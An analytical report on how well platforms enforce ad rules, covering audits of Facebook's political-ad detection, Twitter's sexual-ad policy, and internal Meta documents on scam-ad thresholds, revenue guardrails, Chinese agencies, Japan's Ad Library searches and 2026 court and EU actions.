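Nobody measured Facebook's precision outside the United States. Le Pochat and colleagues thought it was probably worse there, but Edelson told Michigan Public that the pattern of wrong detections was much weaker in other countries. Even if Facebook had never made a wrong detection, the enforcement rate would be only 38%. Precision in the American sample is also uncertain, because the published figure of 0.45 counts all 69 disputed ads as correct detections. If they were all wrong, precision would be 0.22 and the enforcement rate would be 12%, again assuming that American precision applies worldwide.

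A more serious problem is that the published rate includes correct detections from all advertisers but missed ads only from clearly political ones, which makes it too high. For example, if a charity campaigned for a new law without declaring its ads, the ads Facebook caught would count but the ads it missed would not. Among clearly political advertisers alone, Facebook detected 4.9% of undeclared ads. This is the most reliable of the figures because the detected and missed ads come from the same advertisers, although some of the ads may have been political only because of who placed them. The ads should also have been easy to catch, because many of the advertisers had chosen a category such as "Political Candidate" for their pages.

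The count of missed ads is probably too low as well. The study left out advertisers that had never had an ad recognised as political. The team also failed to record about a million political ads that it later found through another of Facebook's tools.

The last row of the table concerns ads that Facebook stopped in ad review. These ads never run or enter the Ad Library, so outsiders cannot count them. If Facebook rejected many ads at this stage, its enforcement rate would be much higher, as with the cloaked ads on Google. Facebook said that before the 2020 election it had rejected about 3.3 million submissions aimed at the United States because the advertisers had not completed the authorisation process. But an advertiser can submit the same ad many times, and Facebook did not say how many of the rejected ads were political. The audit therefore shows that Facebook seldom caught undeclared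 ads from political advertisers once they were running, but not how many it stopped before then.

### Why the share of unlabelled ads varied between countries

In the United States, only 0.85% of ads from clearly political advertisers were neither declared as political by the advertiser nor detected as political by Facebook. Cybersecurity for Democracy puts that share at 34% in Argentina, 37% in North Macedonia and 45% in Malaysia.

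These numbers are based on a total that includes ads that advertisers declared voluntarily. They are therefore not the share of undeclared ads that Facebook missed, although Le Pochat and colleagues describe the 45% that way in their introduction. Of the undeclared ads, Facebook detected 3.7% in the United States (416 of 11,356) and 4.9% worldwide. By this measure, it was no better at catching undeclared ads in the United States than elsewhere. The difference was that American political advertisers declared nearly all their ads.

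Facebook may still be partly responsible for advertisers declaring more of their political ads in the United States. If ad review stops more undeclared ads there, advertisers will learn to declare them, and the audit could not have detected this effect. American advertisers may also know the rules better. Either way, a politician's ad was far more likely to run without a disclosure of who paid for it in Malaysia than in the United States.

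The researchers suspected that Facebook had invested too little outside the United States. Edelson pointed out that a company needs to understand a country's politics before it can list political keywords. One of the Belgian researchers told The Brussels Times that Facebook had probably optimised its system for English. The paper is more cautious, noting that other factors, such as extra attention during an election, could explain some of the differences.

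The Brazilian results are harder to excuse because Facebook would have caught the ads it missed by checking advertisers' registration numbers against an official list. It missed 7,607 ads from candidates and parties in the 2020 municipal elections. That was only 1.57% of the total, because most of these advertisers declared their ads.

### Advertisers who broke the rule again

Facebook took down individual ads but seldom took lasting action against the advertisers behind them. It detected undeclared political ads from 13,900 advertisers. Only 3.3% of those advertisers later lost or deleted their pages, compared with 7.2% of all the pages the researchers tracked.

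All 75 advertisers with the most detections kept running ads. Twenty-two of them declared more of their ads afterwards, but the improvement did not last for 12 of those. Another 48 declared hardly any of their ads, which Facebook often took down in a steady stream. Most of these 48 advertisers were news aggregators, which republish other outlets' stories.

The remaining five advertisers had declared nearly all their ads as political until the American election of November 2020, when Facebook temporarily banned political ads in the United States. They then kept advertising but stopped declaring their ads. Facebook detected 3% of the ads they ran after the election, although it already had months of declarations from them.

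The ban mainly restrained advertisers that were willing to obey it. Le Pochat and colleagues found 1,018 advertisers that had run only declared political ads before the election and ran 71,426 undeclared ones after it. That count may include some permitted ads, because the researchers inferred from the advertisers' history that the ads were political.

Facebook also often removed ads too late to keep people from seeing them. It usually acted within two days, but by then the ads it detected had received between 2.1 and 2.4 billion views. It apparently detected another 49,263 ads only after they had stopped running, so detection added them to the public archive but didn't reduce how many people saw them.

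### Submitting harmless ads to Facebook and Google

Auditors who submit their own ads can see which ones ad review rejects, which they can't see by watching other people's ads. For *Software-Supported Audits of Decision-Making Systems*, Matias, Hounsel and Feamster (2021) submitted only ads that the platforms' rules on political advertising allowed, so every rejection under those rules was a mistake.

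The researchers' software wrote the ads from public data. Some were for music albums by artists who shared a surname with a candidate in the 2018 American midterm elections. The researchers chose these because Facebook had reportedly wrongly classified an ad for Bush's Beans, a food brand, as political. Other ads promoted national parks or parades for Veterans Day, a public holiday. Seven volunteers submitted 477 ads in September and October 2018. Facebook rejected 10 of the 238 ads submitted to it, or 4.2%, and Google rejected none of its 239.

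The 4.2% depends heavily on the mix of ads. Facebook rejected 7 of 40 park ads, 2 of 41 parade ads and 1 of 157 album ads. The park ads urged people to visit before climate change destroyed the park, so a hurried reviewer might well have taken them for campaigning. The researchers appealed two of the rejections, and Facebook reversed both. Nextgov's *We Tested Facebook’s Ad Screeners and Some Were Too Strict* (2018) describes a charity whose appeal failed. Facebook approved its ad for a veterans' fundraiser, then removed it as political, refused the appeal and charged for the ad.

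Matias and colleagues found that 4.2% of harmless ads were wrongly rejected, while Le Pochat and colleagues found that 55% of Facebook's detections were wrong. Both figures can be right because they have different denominators and undeclared political ads are rare.

Google wrongly rejected none of the 239 ads, but the reason is unclear. It may have reviewed them accurately, or it may have hardly enforced its rule at all. Its rule was also narrower, covering election ads but not ads about political issues. Chance may also have played a part, since a company that wrongly rejected 1% of such ads would still reject none of 239 about one time in eleven.

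The team would have had to submit ads that broke the rules to learn whether a platform was judging ads accurately or just not acting on them. It decided against this because the researchers' university was a charity and could not legally campaign. Fake campaign ads might also have influenced voters or caused the volunteers to lose their accounts.

Others have run similar tests by submitting different kinds of forbidden ads. Engadget's *Facebook failed to stop test ads from threatening midterm election workers* describes a 2022 test in which Facebook approved 15 of 20 ads containing threats. TikTok and YouTube stopped all the threats they received and banned the test accounts. Meta replied that the sample was small. It is too small to estimate how often Facebook approves threats in general, but 15 approvals can't be dismissed as bad luck.

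In 2023, 7amleh, a Palestinian digital rights group, submitted ads in Hebrew and Arabic that broke Facebook's rules on violence and dehumanising language. The Intercept (2023) reported that Facebook approved every one. After the journalists asked about the ads, Meta rejected the Hebrew versions but left the Arabic ones approved. 7amleh blamed poor handling of languages other than English. The test supports this only weakly because it included no English ads for comparison, and the threats against American election workers suggest that Facebook had problems with English ads too.

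### Finding ads in a sample of tweets

Twitter, now called X, allowed sexual content in ordinary posts but prohibited it in ads. Because Twitter had no public ad library, Vekaria, Shafiq and Zannettou (2024), in *Auditing the Compliance and Enforcement of Twitter's Advertising Policy*, looked for ads in a random 1% sample of all tweets, which Twitter supplied through a developer interface. They collected nearly 598 million tweets from July to December 2022. Each tweet carried a label naming the program used to write it, and 34,606 came from Twitter's tools for advertisers. Software translated the text where necessary and scored it for sexual content, and the researchers checked the flagged ads by hand. They also checked whether each ad was still online two weeks later.

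They reported that about 38% of the ads broke the rule and that Twitter removed about 63% of these. Both percentages match the counts. The software flagged 13,374 ads (38.6% of the total), and 13,060 (37.7%) remained after the hand check. Of the 13,374 flagged ads, 8,383 (62.7%) had disappeared after two weeks. Excluding the 314 ads that the software had wrongly flagged gives almost the same share.

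An ad may have disappeared because Twitter removed it or suspended the account, or because the advertiser deleted it, so Twitter's own share of removals could be lower than 63%. The percentages also exclude ads that Twitter rejected before they appeared.

It is also unclear how many of the tweets were ads. About 64% of the violating tweets that stayed online consisted of a full stop followed by a string of sexual words, and most of these had no link or picture. The accounts seemed to be automated, and the researchers counted 49 usernames for one of them. It is hard to see why anyone would pay to promote such tweets. Vekaria and colleagues thought that people very rarely used the advertising tools for unpaid posts, but their data could not show whether anyone had paid. If many of the tweets were unpaid spam, the 38% is weak evidence about the ads that users saw. On the other hand, the software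 read only text, so it would have missed explicit pictures and videos with innocent captions.

The removals were inconsistent even so. Twitter took down many of the keyword tweets and left nearly identical ones online. It also seems to have treated languages very differently:

| Language | Violating ads that disappeared | Violating ads that stayed online | Share that disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|
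| Arabic | 250 | 789 | 24% |
| Indonesian | 136 | 504 | 21% |
| Japanese | 5 | 171 | 3% |

The same counts imply a share of about 70% or more for English, since 8,001 English ads disappeared and at most about 3,400 stayed online. Some of the gap may come from differences in the ads, because repetitive English spam is easier to recognise than a carefully written ad. But Japanese was the second most common language, at 13% of the sample, so Twitter is unlikely to have overlooked it because it was rare.

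Over the whole study, an average of about 28% of each day's ads later disappeared. The share rose to about 44% from mid-November 2022, shortly after Elon Musk bought Twitter and dismissed half its staff, including some of its moderators. The number of sexual ads rose at the same time, so there was more to remove.

### The companies' replies and what has changed since

Meta, Facebook's parent company, did not directly contest any of the findings of Le Pochat and colleagues when Protocol presented them. It replied that the vast majority of the political ads in the study were labeled correctly and that less than 5% had potential issues. That is correct, since the 189,641 ads that needed a decision from Facebook were about 4.4% of all the political and detected ads in the study. But the other 95% were labeled correctly because advertisers had declared them, so they are little evidence of how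 well Facebook catches advertisers who don't declare their ads.

Facebook changed its rules in 2019 to accommodate government advertisers, a year after rejecting the national park ads. Matias and colleagues could not establish whether their test influenced the change. Vekaria and colleagues report receiving no reply from Twitter.

Nobody could now repeat the Twitter audit in the same way for free. Twitter cut off the researchers' academic access and removed the label that had identified the ads. In February 2023 it introduced a basic paid plan that allowed 15,000 tweets a month for $200, whereas the team had collected about 100 million a month. Twitter also loosened the rule, and by October 2024 it allowed ads for some dating services, sex toys and condoms. A new audit might therefore find fewer violations even if the ads were the same.

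Researchers have lost some access to Meta's data and gained some. In August 2024 the company closed CrowdTangle, a research tool whose lists had helped Le Pochat and colleagues identify political advertisers. But *Fifty Shades of Greenwashing* (2025), a study of climate advertising, used information on whom political advertisers try to reach, which Meta began publishing in May 2022. The European Union's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, also made the company provide data on all ads aimed at EU countries, including those it does not consider political.

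*Beyond the Guidelines* (Bouchaud and Liénard, 2024) used this data to estimate that, in 16 EU countries, Meta acted on only 7.7% of undeclared political ads, and that over 60% of the ads it did act on fell outside its own definition of a political ad. AI Forensics' *No Embargo In Sight* (2024), which was based on related work by Bouchaud, estimated that Meta caught less than 5% of undeclared ads. A few years earlier, Le Pochat and colleagues had found that Facebook caught 4.9% of undeclared ads and that 55% of its detections were wrong, so its detection had probably not improved much.

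Detection has since become more important in the EU. Meta announced in *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025) that it would stop accepting such ads there from early October 2025. Euronews (2025) reported that most of a new EU regulation on political advertising, which Meta called unworkable, would apply from 10 October. Google had announced a similar withdrawal in November 2024, according to Pulse-Z. Most political ads carried a label under the old rule because advertisers had declared them. Since declared ads cannot run under a ban, enforcement depends almost entirely on the platform's own detection.

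Early evidence suggests that some political advertisers have got around Meta's ban. SEE Check's *The Consequences of Meta’s Political Ad Ban* describes 181 ads, 19 of which Meta removed as political. The others avoided party branding and promoted surveys, local events, government initiatives or a politician's personal image. Meta's rules may have allowed some of these, so the share removed is not an enforcement rate. The ban also stops fact-checkers and civil society groups from promoting work that touches on elections or public policy.

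## How Meta decides when to ban a suspected scammer

An outsider who sees a scam ad can't tell whether the platform overlooked the advertiser or suspected fraud and left the account open. Internal documents from Meta help answer that question. Reuters reviewed a collection of them spanning four years and described them in a series of articles in November and December 2025, reprinted on the Pulitzer Prizes' page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. According to these articles, Meta often strongly suspected an advertiser of fraud and kept selling it ads.

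Meta's spokesperson Andy Stone told Reuters that the documents gave a selective, distorted picture of how the company deals with fraud. That is hard to check because only Meta knows what its other files contain. Stone also responded to many individual claims, and some of his answers change what the numbers mean.

### What a 95% threshold implies

Meta's automated systems estimate how likely an advertiser is to be committing fraud. According to Reuters, the company banned an advertiser only if that estimate was at least 95%. If 1,000 advertisers each had an accurate estimate of 90%, about 900 of them would be scammers, but Meta would ban none of the 1,000.

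Whether this is too cautious depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let *p* be the probability that an advertiser is a scammer, C_false the cost of banning an honest advertiser, and C_miss the cost of leaving a scammer alone. A ban is a mistake only if the advertiser is honest, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_false. Leaving the advertiser alone is a mistake only if it is a scammer, so the expected cost of that is *p* × C_miss. Banning is the cheaper choice when

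*p* × C_miss > (1 − *p*) × C_false

which rearranges to

*p* > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If banning an honest advertiser is as bad as missing a scammer, the platform should ban any advertiser that is more likely than not to be a scammer. If a wrongful ban is four times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 4/5, or 80%. A threshold of 95% is right only if a wrongful ban is 19 times as bad as a missed scammer, since 19/(19 + 1) = 0.95.

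There is a case for a high threshold, because a small shop that finds most of its customers on Instagram could go out of business after a wrongful ban. But a scammer who stays can take several people's savings, and if those losses count in full, it is hard to justify treating a wrongful ban as 19 times as bad as a missed scammer. Victims bear most of these losses, so a company that considered only its own losses would choose a higher threshold than one that considered everybody's.

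The ratio also depends on how accurate Meta's estimates are, which Reuters did not report. If only 80% of the advertisers that the system scored at 95% were scammers, Meta would in practice be treating a wrongful ban as four times as bad as failing to ban a scammer.

### Higher prices for suspects

Advertisers on Meta compete for space in automated auctions. In 2024, the company began to make suspected scammers who fell below the threshold for a ban pay more to win them. Staff called these higher prices "penalty bids" and described them as a centrepiece of the effort to reduce scams. A suspect who has to pay more makes less profit and reaches fewer people.

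With the penalties, Meta sells fewer ads to suspected scammers but earns more from each one, which offsets part of the loss. Stone said the aim was to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that tests in the following months showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue. If he is right, the penalties cost Meta money overall, which counts against the suspicion that it introduced them to profit from fraud.

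The ratio of 19 is based on the assumption that the only alternative to a ban is to do nothing, but Meta can also impose penalties. Suppose a penalty prevents half the harm a scammer would do and harms an honest advertiser a tenth as much as a ban. Compared with the penalty, a ban prevents the other half of the scammer's harm but adds nine tenths of the harm of a ban to an honest advertiser. With these invented fractions, a 95% threshold implies that a wrongful ban is about 11 times as harmful as a miss (19 × 0.5/0.9).

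Higher prices probably deter the most profitable frauds least. If the price of reaching a thousand people rises from $10 to $15, a scammer who expects to make $12 from them will give up, but one who expects to make $100 will carry on. Beijing Tengze Technology, which Meta charged more, was among Meta's 200 largest advertisers worldwide, although Meta had found that over half of the company's ads broke the rules on deceptive practices. Meta told Reuters that it later cut ties with the company, but did not say when. Reporters who visited the area of the company's registered headquarters found that the address did not exist.

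### How much money was at stake

In late 2024 Meta projected that ads for scams, illegal gambling and other banned products would bring in 10.1% of that year's revenue, or about $16 billion. Stone said the estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive" because it covered many legitimate ads. He said the company had since found the true number to be lower, but declined to provide it. Meta told the technology newsletter *Platformer* that fraud made up less than 10% of its revenue, according to the newsletter's article *Meta has a scam problem*. That is compatible with the 10.1% estimate, which also included gambling and banned goods.

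A narrower internal estimate put revenue from "higher risk" scam ads, those with clear signs of fraud, at about $7 billion a year, or roughly 4% of Meta's 2024 revenue. Meta estimated that it showed users 15 billion such ads a day. Stone objected to the 10.1% figure, so the narrower estimate may be the better guide. Craig Silverman, a journalist who has investigated scam ads for years, argued in Indicator, a publication on digital deception, that Meta earns billions from scam ads even if $16 billion is too high.

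Meta planned to reduce the 10.1% to 7.3% by the end of 2025, 6% by the end of 2026 and 5.8% in 2027. It worried that a faster reduction would upset its business projections. In the first half of 2025, according to a February document, the team that vetted questionable advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of total revenue, about $135 million. The manager in charge wrote, "We have specific revenue guardrails." Stone said the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

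Comparing the $135 million with the $3.5 billion that Meta earned every six months from the scam ads it considered legally riskiest makes the limit look tighter than it was. When Meta removes an ad, another advertiser usually takes the space, so the company loses only the difference between the two prices. Meta's target for 2025 also required it to cut revenue from banned ads by an amount equal to 2.8% of its total revenue, far more than the guardrail's 0.15%. Unless Meta expected other ads to replace nearly all of that money, the guardrail can't have covered everything the company did about scams.

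The guardrail matters more for what it counted. According to the manager, it included revenue from scam ads as well as from harmless ads blocked by mistake. In other words, Meta treated the loss of a scammer's money as a cost of enforcement. If R is the revenue that the platform loses by banning an advertiser, guilty or not, and C_false now stands for the other costs of a wrongful ban, the rule becomes

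*p* > (C_false + R) / (C_false + C_miss)

Suppose that a wrongful ban and a miss each cost 10. Without R, the threshold is 50%. If R is 9, it rises to 19/20, again 95%. A 95% threshold can therefore come from great concern for honest advertisers or from reluctance to lose revenue, and we can't tell which from the threshold alone. If R is as large as C_miss, the platform will not ban even an advertiser it knows to be a scammer.

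Fines raise C_miss, but Meta did not expect them to raise it by much. It anticipated penalties of up to $1 billion. According to a November 2024 document, the $3.5 billion from six months of risky ads would almost certainly exceed "the cost of any regulatory settlement involving scam ads". The document also recorded that the company's leaders had decided to act only in response to impending regulation. Stone denied that this was Meta's policy.

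### Repeat offenders and ignored reports

Meta also tolerated repeated violations. According to a 2024 document, a small advertiser had to be flagged for promoting financial fraud at least eight times before Meta blocked it. Some big spenders, which Meta called "High Value Accounts", could collect more than 500 strikes without Meta banning them.

Uncertainty about whether the flags were correct is a poor explanation for the eight strikes. If each flag had an independent, even chance of being wrong, the chance that all eight were wrong would be about 0.4%. The 500 strikes are harder to judge, because an honest company that ran 100,000 ads would collect that many if the system wrongly flagged one ad in 200. Meta could have allowed for this by setting a limit on the share of an advertiser's ads that broke the rules. An allowance that depends on spending also protects the advertisers whose bans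 would cost Meta the most. Reuters printed no reply from Meta on the strikes.

Some Meta employees tried to draw attention to the worst offenders. In 2025 one of them began circulating a weekly report on the "Scammiest Scammer", the advertiser with the most user complaints about scams in the past week. Reuters checked five accounts from one report and found two still active more than six months later. Meta took them down after Reuters asked about them.

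Users' own reports had little effect either. In 2023, safety staff estimated that Facebook and Instagram users were filing about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters who had messaged them. Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of these reports, and its goal was to lower that to no more than 75%. The reports concerned messages rather than ads, so the 96% does not measure enforcement against advertisers.

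Meta's main evidence of improvement is that user reports of scam ads fell by 58% over 18 months. Platformer questioned how much a decline in reports shows when the company fails to act on so many valid ones. Reports could fall because there are fewer scams or because users have learned that reporting is pointless. To tell the two apart, Meta would have to check a random sample of all the ads it showed.

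Stone also said that Meta had removed 134 million pieces of scam ad content so far in 2025. *Platformer* compared this with the 415 million scam ads that Google removed in 2024 and took the lower figure as a sign that Meta was doing worse. But Google sells more advertising, so it may have received more scam ads, and the two companies may count removals differently.

### Scams that broke no written rule

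In late 2024, Singapore police gave Meta 146 examples of scams aimed at people in the country. Meta's staff concluded that only 23% violated the company's policies. The rest, according to an internal presentation, "violate the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". They included offers of 80% off a designer brand, promotions for fake concert tickets, and job ads from people posing as large technology companies.

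A lower threshold for banning would not have caught these cases if the system looked only for violations of the written rules. The gap also affects how well enforcement appears to work. If Meta had removed all 34 of the ads that broke its rules and none of the others, its enforcement rate would have been 100% by its own standard and 23% by the police's. But the police list was not a random sample, so the share of all scams that fall outside Meta's rules could be quite different.

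Some of these ads are hard to write a rule for, because a ban on offers that seem too good to be true would also catch a shop that is closing down and really selling clothes at 80% off. Impersonation is easier to define, but Meta's rules apparently missed some of that too. In April 2025, staff found $250,000 worth of scam cryptocurrency ads from an account that claimed to belong to Canada's prime minister. "Current policies would not flag this account!" one of them wrote. Stone said that Meta removed the ads for other reasons.

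### The team that halved banned ads from China

China blocks Facebook and Instagram but lets Chinese companies use them to advertise abroad. These companies spent more than $18 billion with Meta in 2024. Meta calculated that about 19% of this money, over $3 billion, paid for ads for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. It believed that about a quarter of all such ads on its platforms worldwide came from China.

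Meta sells most of its ads in China through 11 large agencies, which recruit smaller agencies to find advertisers, so Meta often does not know whose ads it is running. It also gave the large agencies special protection against wrongful removals. When the automated systems flagged one of their ads, the ad stayed up until an employee reviewed it, which could take days or never happen. Staff noted that the delay gave scammers enough time to reach a huge audience.

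Jeff Horwitz, one of the Reuters reporters, tested the system with ads that promised a return of 10% a week. He told three smaller agencies that he meant to break Meta's rules, and all three agreed to help. Each charged him $30 or less to sign up, plus a share of what he spent. The ads reached more than 20,000 people. In his earlier test without such an agency, Meta often shut down flagged ads immediately. The later test shows that a stranger could obtain the protection cheaply, but it used too few ads to measure how often the protection lets scams through.

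In 2024 Meta set up a team to deal with fraud from China. During the second half of that year, banned ads fell from 19% to 9% of the company's Chinese revenue. Late in the year, after what a document called an "Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck" (chief executive Mark Zuckerberg), Meta asked the team to pause its work and then disbanded it. The company also lifted a freeze on approving new Chinese agencies and shelved other measures that had worked in tests. By mid-2025, banned ads had climbed back to about 16% of Chinese revenue.

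Stone said that the team was always meant to be temporary and that Zuckerberg had not ordered its end. He said Zuckerberg's instruction was to redouble efforts against scams everywhere, including in China. Stone also said that the teams had doubled their target for reducing scams, according to Lazarus's *Fortune* article, *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals ‘disappointing’ ad fraud epidemic* (2025). Even if this is all true, the share of banned ads from China rose after the team ended.

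The new agencies probably explain only a small part of the rise. In late 2024 they were bringing in about $240 million a year, half of it from ads that broke the rules. That half was less than 1% of Meta's Chinese revenue, while the share of banned ads rose by seven percentage points. Stone said Meta had frozen approvals again before the end of 2024. Unless these agencies grew very quickly, most of the increase must have come from elsewhere, perhaps from established agencies that no longer had a special team watching them.

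A decision in May 2025 shows how revenue affected individual cases. Staff found 800 accounts that had run $28 million of rule-breaking ads in a month. More than three quarters of that came from accounts with the agencies' special protections. When one employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies, another replied that it would not, because "the revenue impact is too high". The enforcement team instead proposed closing accounts responsible for $2.8 million of those ads, but first wanted to check that colleagues in charge of ad growth did not object. Stone said that these numbers were not final and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts.

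The staff did not expect even this to last, since advertisers could move to accounts that were still open. Rob Leathern, who once led Meta's work on ad integrity, told Lazarus that a platform could measure each partner's violation rate and drop the worst ones. Meta has chosen a milder penalty and pays agencies a lower commission if they bring in too many bad ads.

Meta also said that it had blocked or removed 46 million ads from its Chinese partners over 18 months, usually before anyone saw them. It told *Fortune* that it had proactively detected more than 99% of violating reseller accounts. That percentage covers only accounts that Meta found to be violating its fraud policies, so it shows that Meta seldom needed a tip to find them, but not how many others it missed.

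### Regulators and courts in 2026

In *Analyse des Betrugsökosystems Online-Werbung auf Meta-Plattformen*, a study for Austria's media regulator, Auer, Müller-Naendrup and Trell (2025) searched Meta's Ad Library for typical scam keywords and found 634,041 fraudulent or problematic ads in three months, about 70% of them for online gambling. Meta had already removed 62.4% of the ads when the researchers collected them. The search missed ads without the keywords and ads Meta had stopped before they ran, so this figure isn't Meta's enforcement rate. Many of the ads ran for only a few days or hours, so removal may often have come too late to matter.

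The researchers also found new ads from pages that Meta had marked as disabled for breaking its advertising rules. Scammers who lose an account usually open another under a slightly different name, but in these cases they could apparently keep advertising from the disabled pages.

A German court has ruled on Meta's response to specific warnings about scammers who used a financial website's brand and its founder's face to promote dubious investments. Nicolas (2026) reports in *Meta haftet für Fake-Werbung auf Facebook und Instagram* that the victims of the impersonation sent Meta almost 260 reports in August 2024 alone. Meta took up to 62 days to remove some of the ads, and identical or equivalent ones reappeared.

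On 16 September 2026 the regional court in Frankfurt held Meta liable for fake ads. The court rejected Meta's defence that it had not known about individual ads, partly because Meta's auction decides which ads appear and when. Meta must stop showing such ads, pay for future damage from them and disclose what it earned. Meta can appeal, and told The News International, in *Meta hit by German court ruling over fake ads* (2026), that it disagreed with the decision, had taken proactive countermeasures and had removed the ads it was told about.

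Rulings like this could change how certain Meta must be before banning a suspect makes financial sense. If liability made a missed scammer four times as costly to Meta and nothing else changed, a threshold of 95% would fall to about 83%, or 19/(19 + 4). Silverman has proposed also making platforms give up what they earn from scam ads. A platform would then lose no revenue by banning a scammer, though it would still lose some by banning an honest advertiser.

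The European Commission has gone further than the German court by examining Meta's system as a whole. On 3 December 2026, it announced its preliminary finding that Meta had neither properly assessed the risk of scam ads nor done enough to reduce it (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). It said, for example, that Meta lacked adequate measures to detect fake accounts that post scam ads in large numbers. It also found Meta's tools for reporting such ads inadequate, which is another reason to be careful with the 58% fall in user reports. The Commission wants Meta to find out who is behind each ad, for instance through identity checks.

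These findings are preliminary, and Meta can still respond. If the Commission confirms them, it can fine Meta up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover, or about $12 billion at its 2025 revenue, compared with the $1 billion Meta had once expected to pay. Meta "firmly" rejected the findings, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026), and pointed to the 159 million ads and 16 million scam-related accounts it had removed in a year.

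In the United States, no court has yet found Meta liable for scam ads. Santa Clara County, California, sued Meta in May 2026, alleging that it charges likely scammers a premium and limits enforcement to protect revenue. BLB&G's *Santa Clara County Counsel Files Landmark Civil Prosecution Taking On Meta’s Role* (2026), an announcement from a law firm representing the county, repeats many of the numbers from the Reuters articles and does not independently confirm them. Meta told Quartz (2026) that the claim relied on reporting that "distorts our motives". The US Virgin Islands filed a similar suit in December 2025, which, according to VI Consortium (2026), asks the court to make Meta give up its profits.

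Section 230, a provision of American law, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. American Banker's *Scam ads used a BofA exec. Now Meta faces the fallout* describes a suit by investors who say they lost more than $300 million in a stock fraud that began with ads on Facebook and Instagram. In 2026 a federal judge let the case proceed because Meta's advertising tools may have helped create the ads. In Horwitz's own test, such a tool had suggested adding the line "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" to his fake investment offer.

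The judge did not decide whether Meta was liable. Eric Goldman, a law professor who has studied Section 230 for decades, told *American Banker* that the decision and a similar one from 2024 were outliers. He said the appeals court that covers both cases has kept rejecting attempts to get around Section 230 by pointing to a platform's algorithms. More evidence may still emerge, since both cases have reached or are nearing the stage at which Meta may have to hand over internal records.

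## How Meta met pressure over scam ads in Japan and Taiwan

Fines and lawsuits usually come after people have lost their money. Some regulators have tried to act earlier by making platforms verify advertisers, which means checking an advertiser's identity before its ads can run. Without this check, a person needs only an account to buy most ads on Facebook or Instagram, and anyone can open one with an email address or phone number, a name and a date of birth. If Meta bans a scammer whose identity it never checked, the same person can sign up again.

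Another Reuters article based on Meta's internal documents, published on 31 December 2025 and reprinted by Carrier Management, describes how the company responded to pressure from Japan and Taiwan over scam ads. In Japan, Meta made the ads harder to find, and the government did not require verification. Taiwan required it, and Meta complied. Meta spokesperson Stone denied that the company had tried to stall or weaken regulation. He said verification was "not a silver bullet" and worked best together with more effective tools.

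### Repeating the regulators' searches in Japan

In 2024, ads for fraudulent investments and fake celebrity endorsements made with AI upset Japanese regulators. Meta feared that Japan would soon make it verify every advertiser. Its staff noticed that the regulators were judging the company by a "simple test" of searching the Ad Library to see how many scams came up.

Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan most often used to find scam ads in the library. They repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted ads that looked fraudulent. Within a few months they were finding fewer than 100 a week, and in the last four days of the effort they found none. A prominent ruling-party legislator told a Japanese news outlet that fraudulent ads were already decreasing, a remark Meta's staff noted in a memo. Japan did not make verification compulsory. The ministry declined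 to comment, so nobody outside the government knows how much the cleaner search results influenced that decision.

Stone said there was nothing misleading about removing scam ads. He said Meta also deletes these ads from its platforms, so fewer scam ads in the library means fewer on Facebook and Instagram. The deletions did protect people who would otherwise have seen the ads. But the number of scam ads found in a library search reliably indicates the number on the platforms only if Meta treats ads that match the search the same way as all other ads.

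Suppose there are 10,000 scam ads in Japan and regulators find 500 of them with their usual searches. If Meta improved its detection and halved the number of scams of every kind, regulators would find about 250 and correctly conclude that the problem had halved. If staff instead deleted only those 500 ads, regulators would find none, although 9,500 would still be running. The number of scam ads could double without regulators noticing, as long as staff kept deleting the ads that those searches find.

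The staff's own words suggest that they had reasons for the searches beyond finding scams. They wrote about managing the "prevalence perception" of scam ads and making problematic content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists". Sandeep Abraham, who investigated fraud at Meta until 2023, called the practice "regulatory theater".

### Changes to the Ad Library

Meta also changed the library's search to show only active ads by default, which left out ads that Meta had already blocked. Stone's reply does not apply here, because the change made the results look cleaner without removing any ads from the platform. Managers had also proposed removing keyword search, which let people easily find scams by searching for phrases such as "guaranteed profit". They kept it because they feared how regulators would react, and Stone said Meta was not considering removing it.

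Another change made Meta's systems check ads again whenever they appeared in a new search. Meta could then catch scams it had missed, but only if they appeared in someone's search. The change also makes outside audits harder. If an auditor collects ads by searching the library and checks two weeks later how many are gone, the search may have caused some of the removals, in which case the auditor will overestimate how many scam ads Meta normally catches. An auditor who uses obvious keywords may also find too few scams. Both problems could have affected the Austrian study that searched the library for typical scam terms.

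Meta later used the method elsewhere. Staff compiled long lists of keywords for each country to imitate what regulators might search for. They made these searches part of a "general global playbook" for markets including the United States, Europe, India and Brazil.

The playbook was mainly a plan for delaying compulsory advertiser verification. A year before it expected a new rule, Meta would offer voluntary verification and ask the regulator for time to let it work. Six months later, it would require verification from "new and risky" advertisers. If the regulator still insisted on verifying everyone, Meta would keep asking for an extension.

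In 2025, Hong Kong adopted a voluntary anti-scam charter that Meta's staff had helped financial regulators draft. A Meta lobbyist wrote that the final text contained no new commitments. The lobbyist credited the negotiations with getting Hong Kong to relax rules that would have forced Meta to verify financial advertisers. The regulators said that those involved in the charter had no power to require verification.

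### A fine for every ad in Taiwan

In 2023, after a sharp rise in ads for investment scams, Taiwan passed a law ordering platforms to verify advertisers of financial products. Regulators also wanted Meta to respond to fraud reports within 24 hours. Here too, Meta asked for more time and got it, but months later the government was still dissatisfied. In 2024 it extended the verification requirement to all advertisers. According to Meta's staff, regulators said they would fine the company $180,000 for every scam ad it ran from an unverified advertiser.

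Staff calculated that the fines for ignoring the rule would exceed Meta's entire profit in Taiwan, so leaving the country would be cheaper than disobeying. According to the documents, about 18% of Meta's advertising in Taiwan, worth $342 million a year, broke its rules on false advertising or banned products. At $180,000 per ad, fines for 1,900 ads would equal that revenue, and fines for about 10,600 ads would equal all of Meta's advertising revenue in Taiwan, roughly $1.9 billion a year.

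Meta rushed to verify its advertisers before the deadline. It had been much less worried about fines worldwide, which it expected to be far smaller than its revenue from scam ads. But Taiwan's fine grew with every ad, so each scam ad Meta stopped there could save it $180,000. Stopping another ad saves nothing for a company that expects a single settlement, however large.

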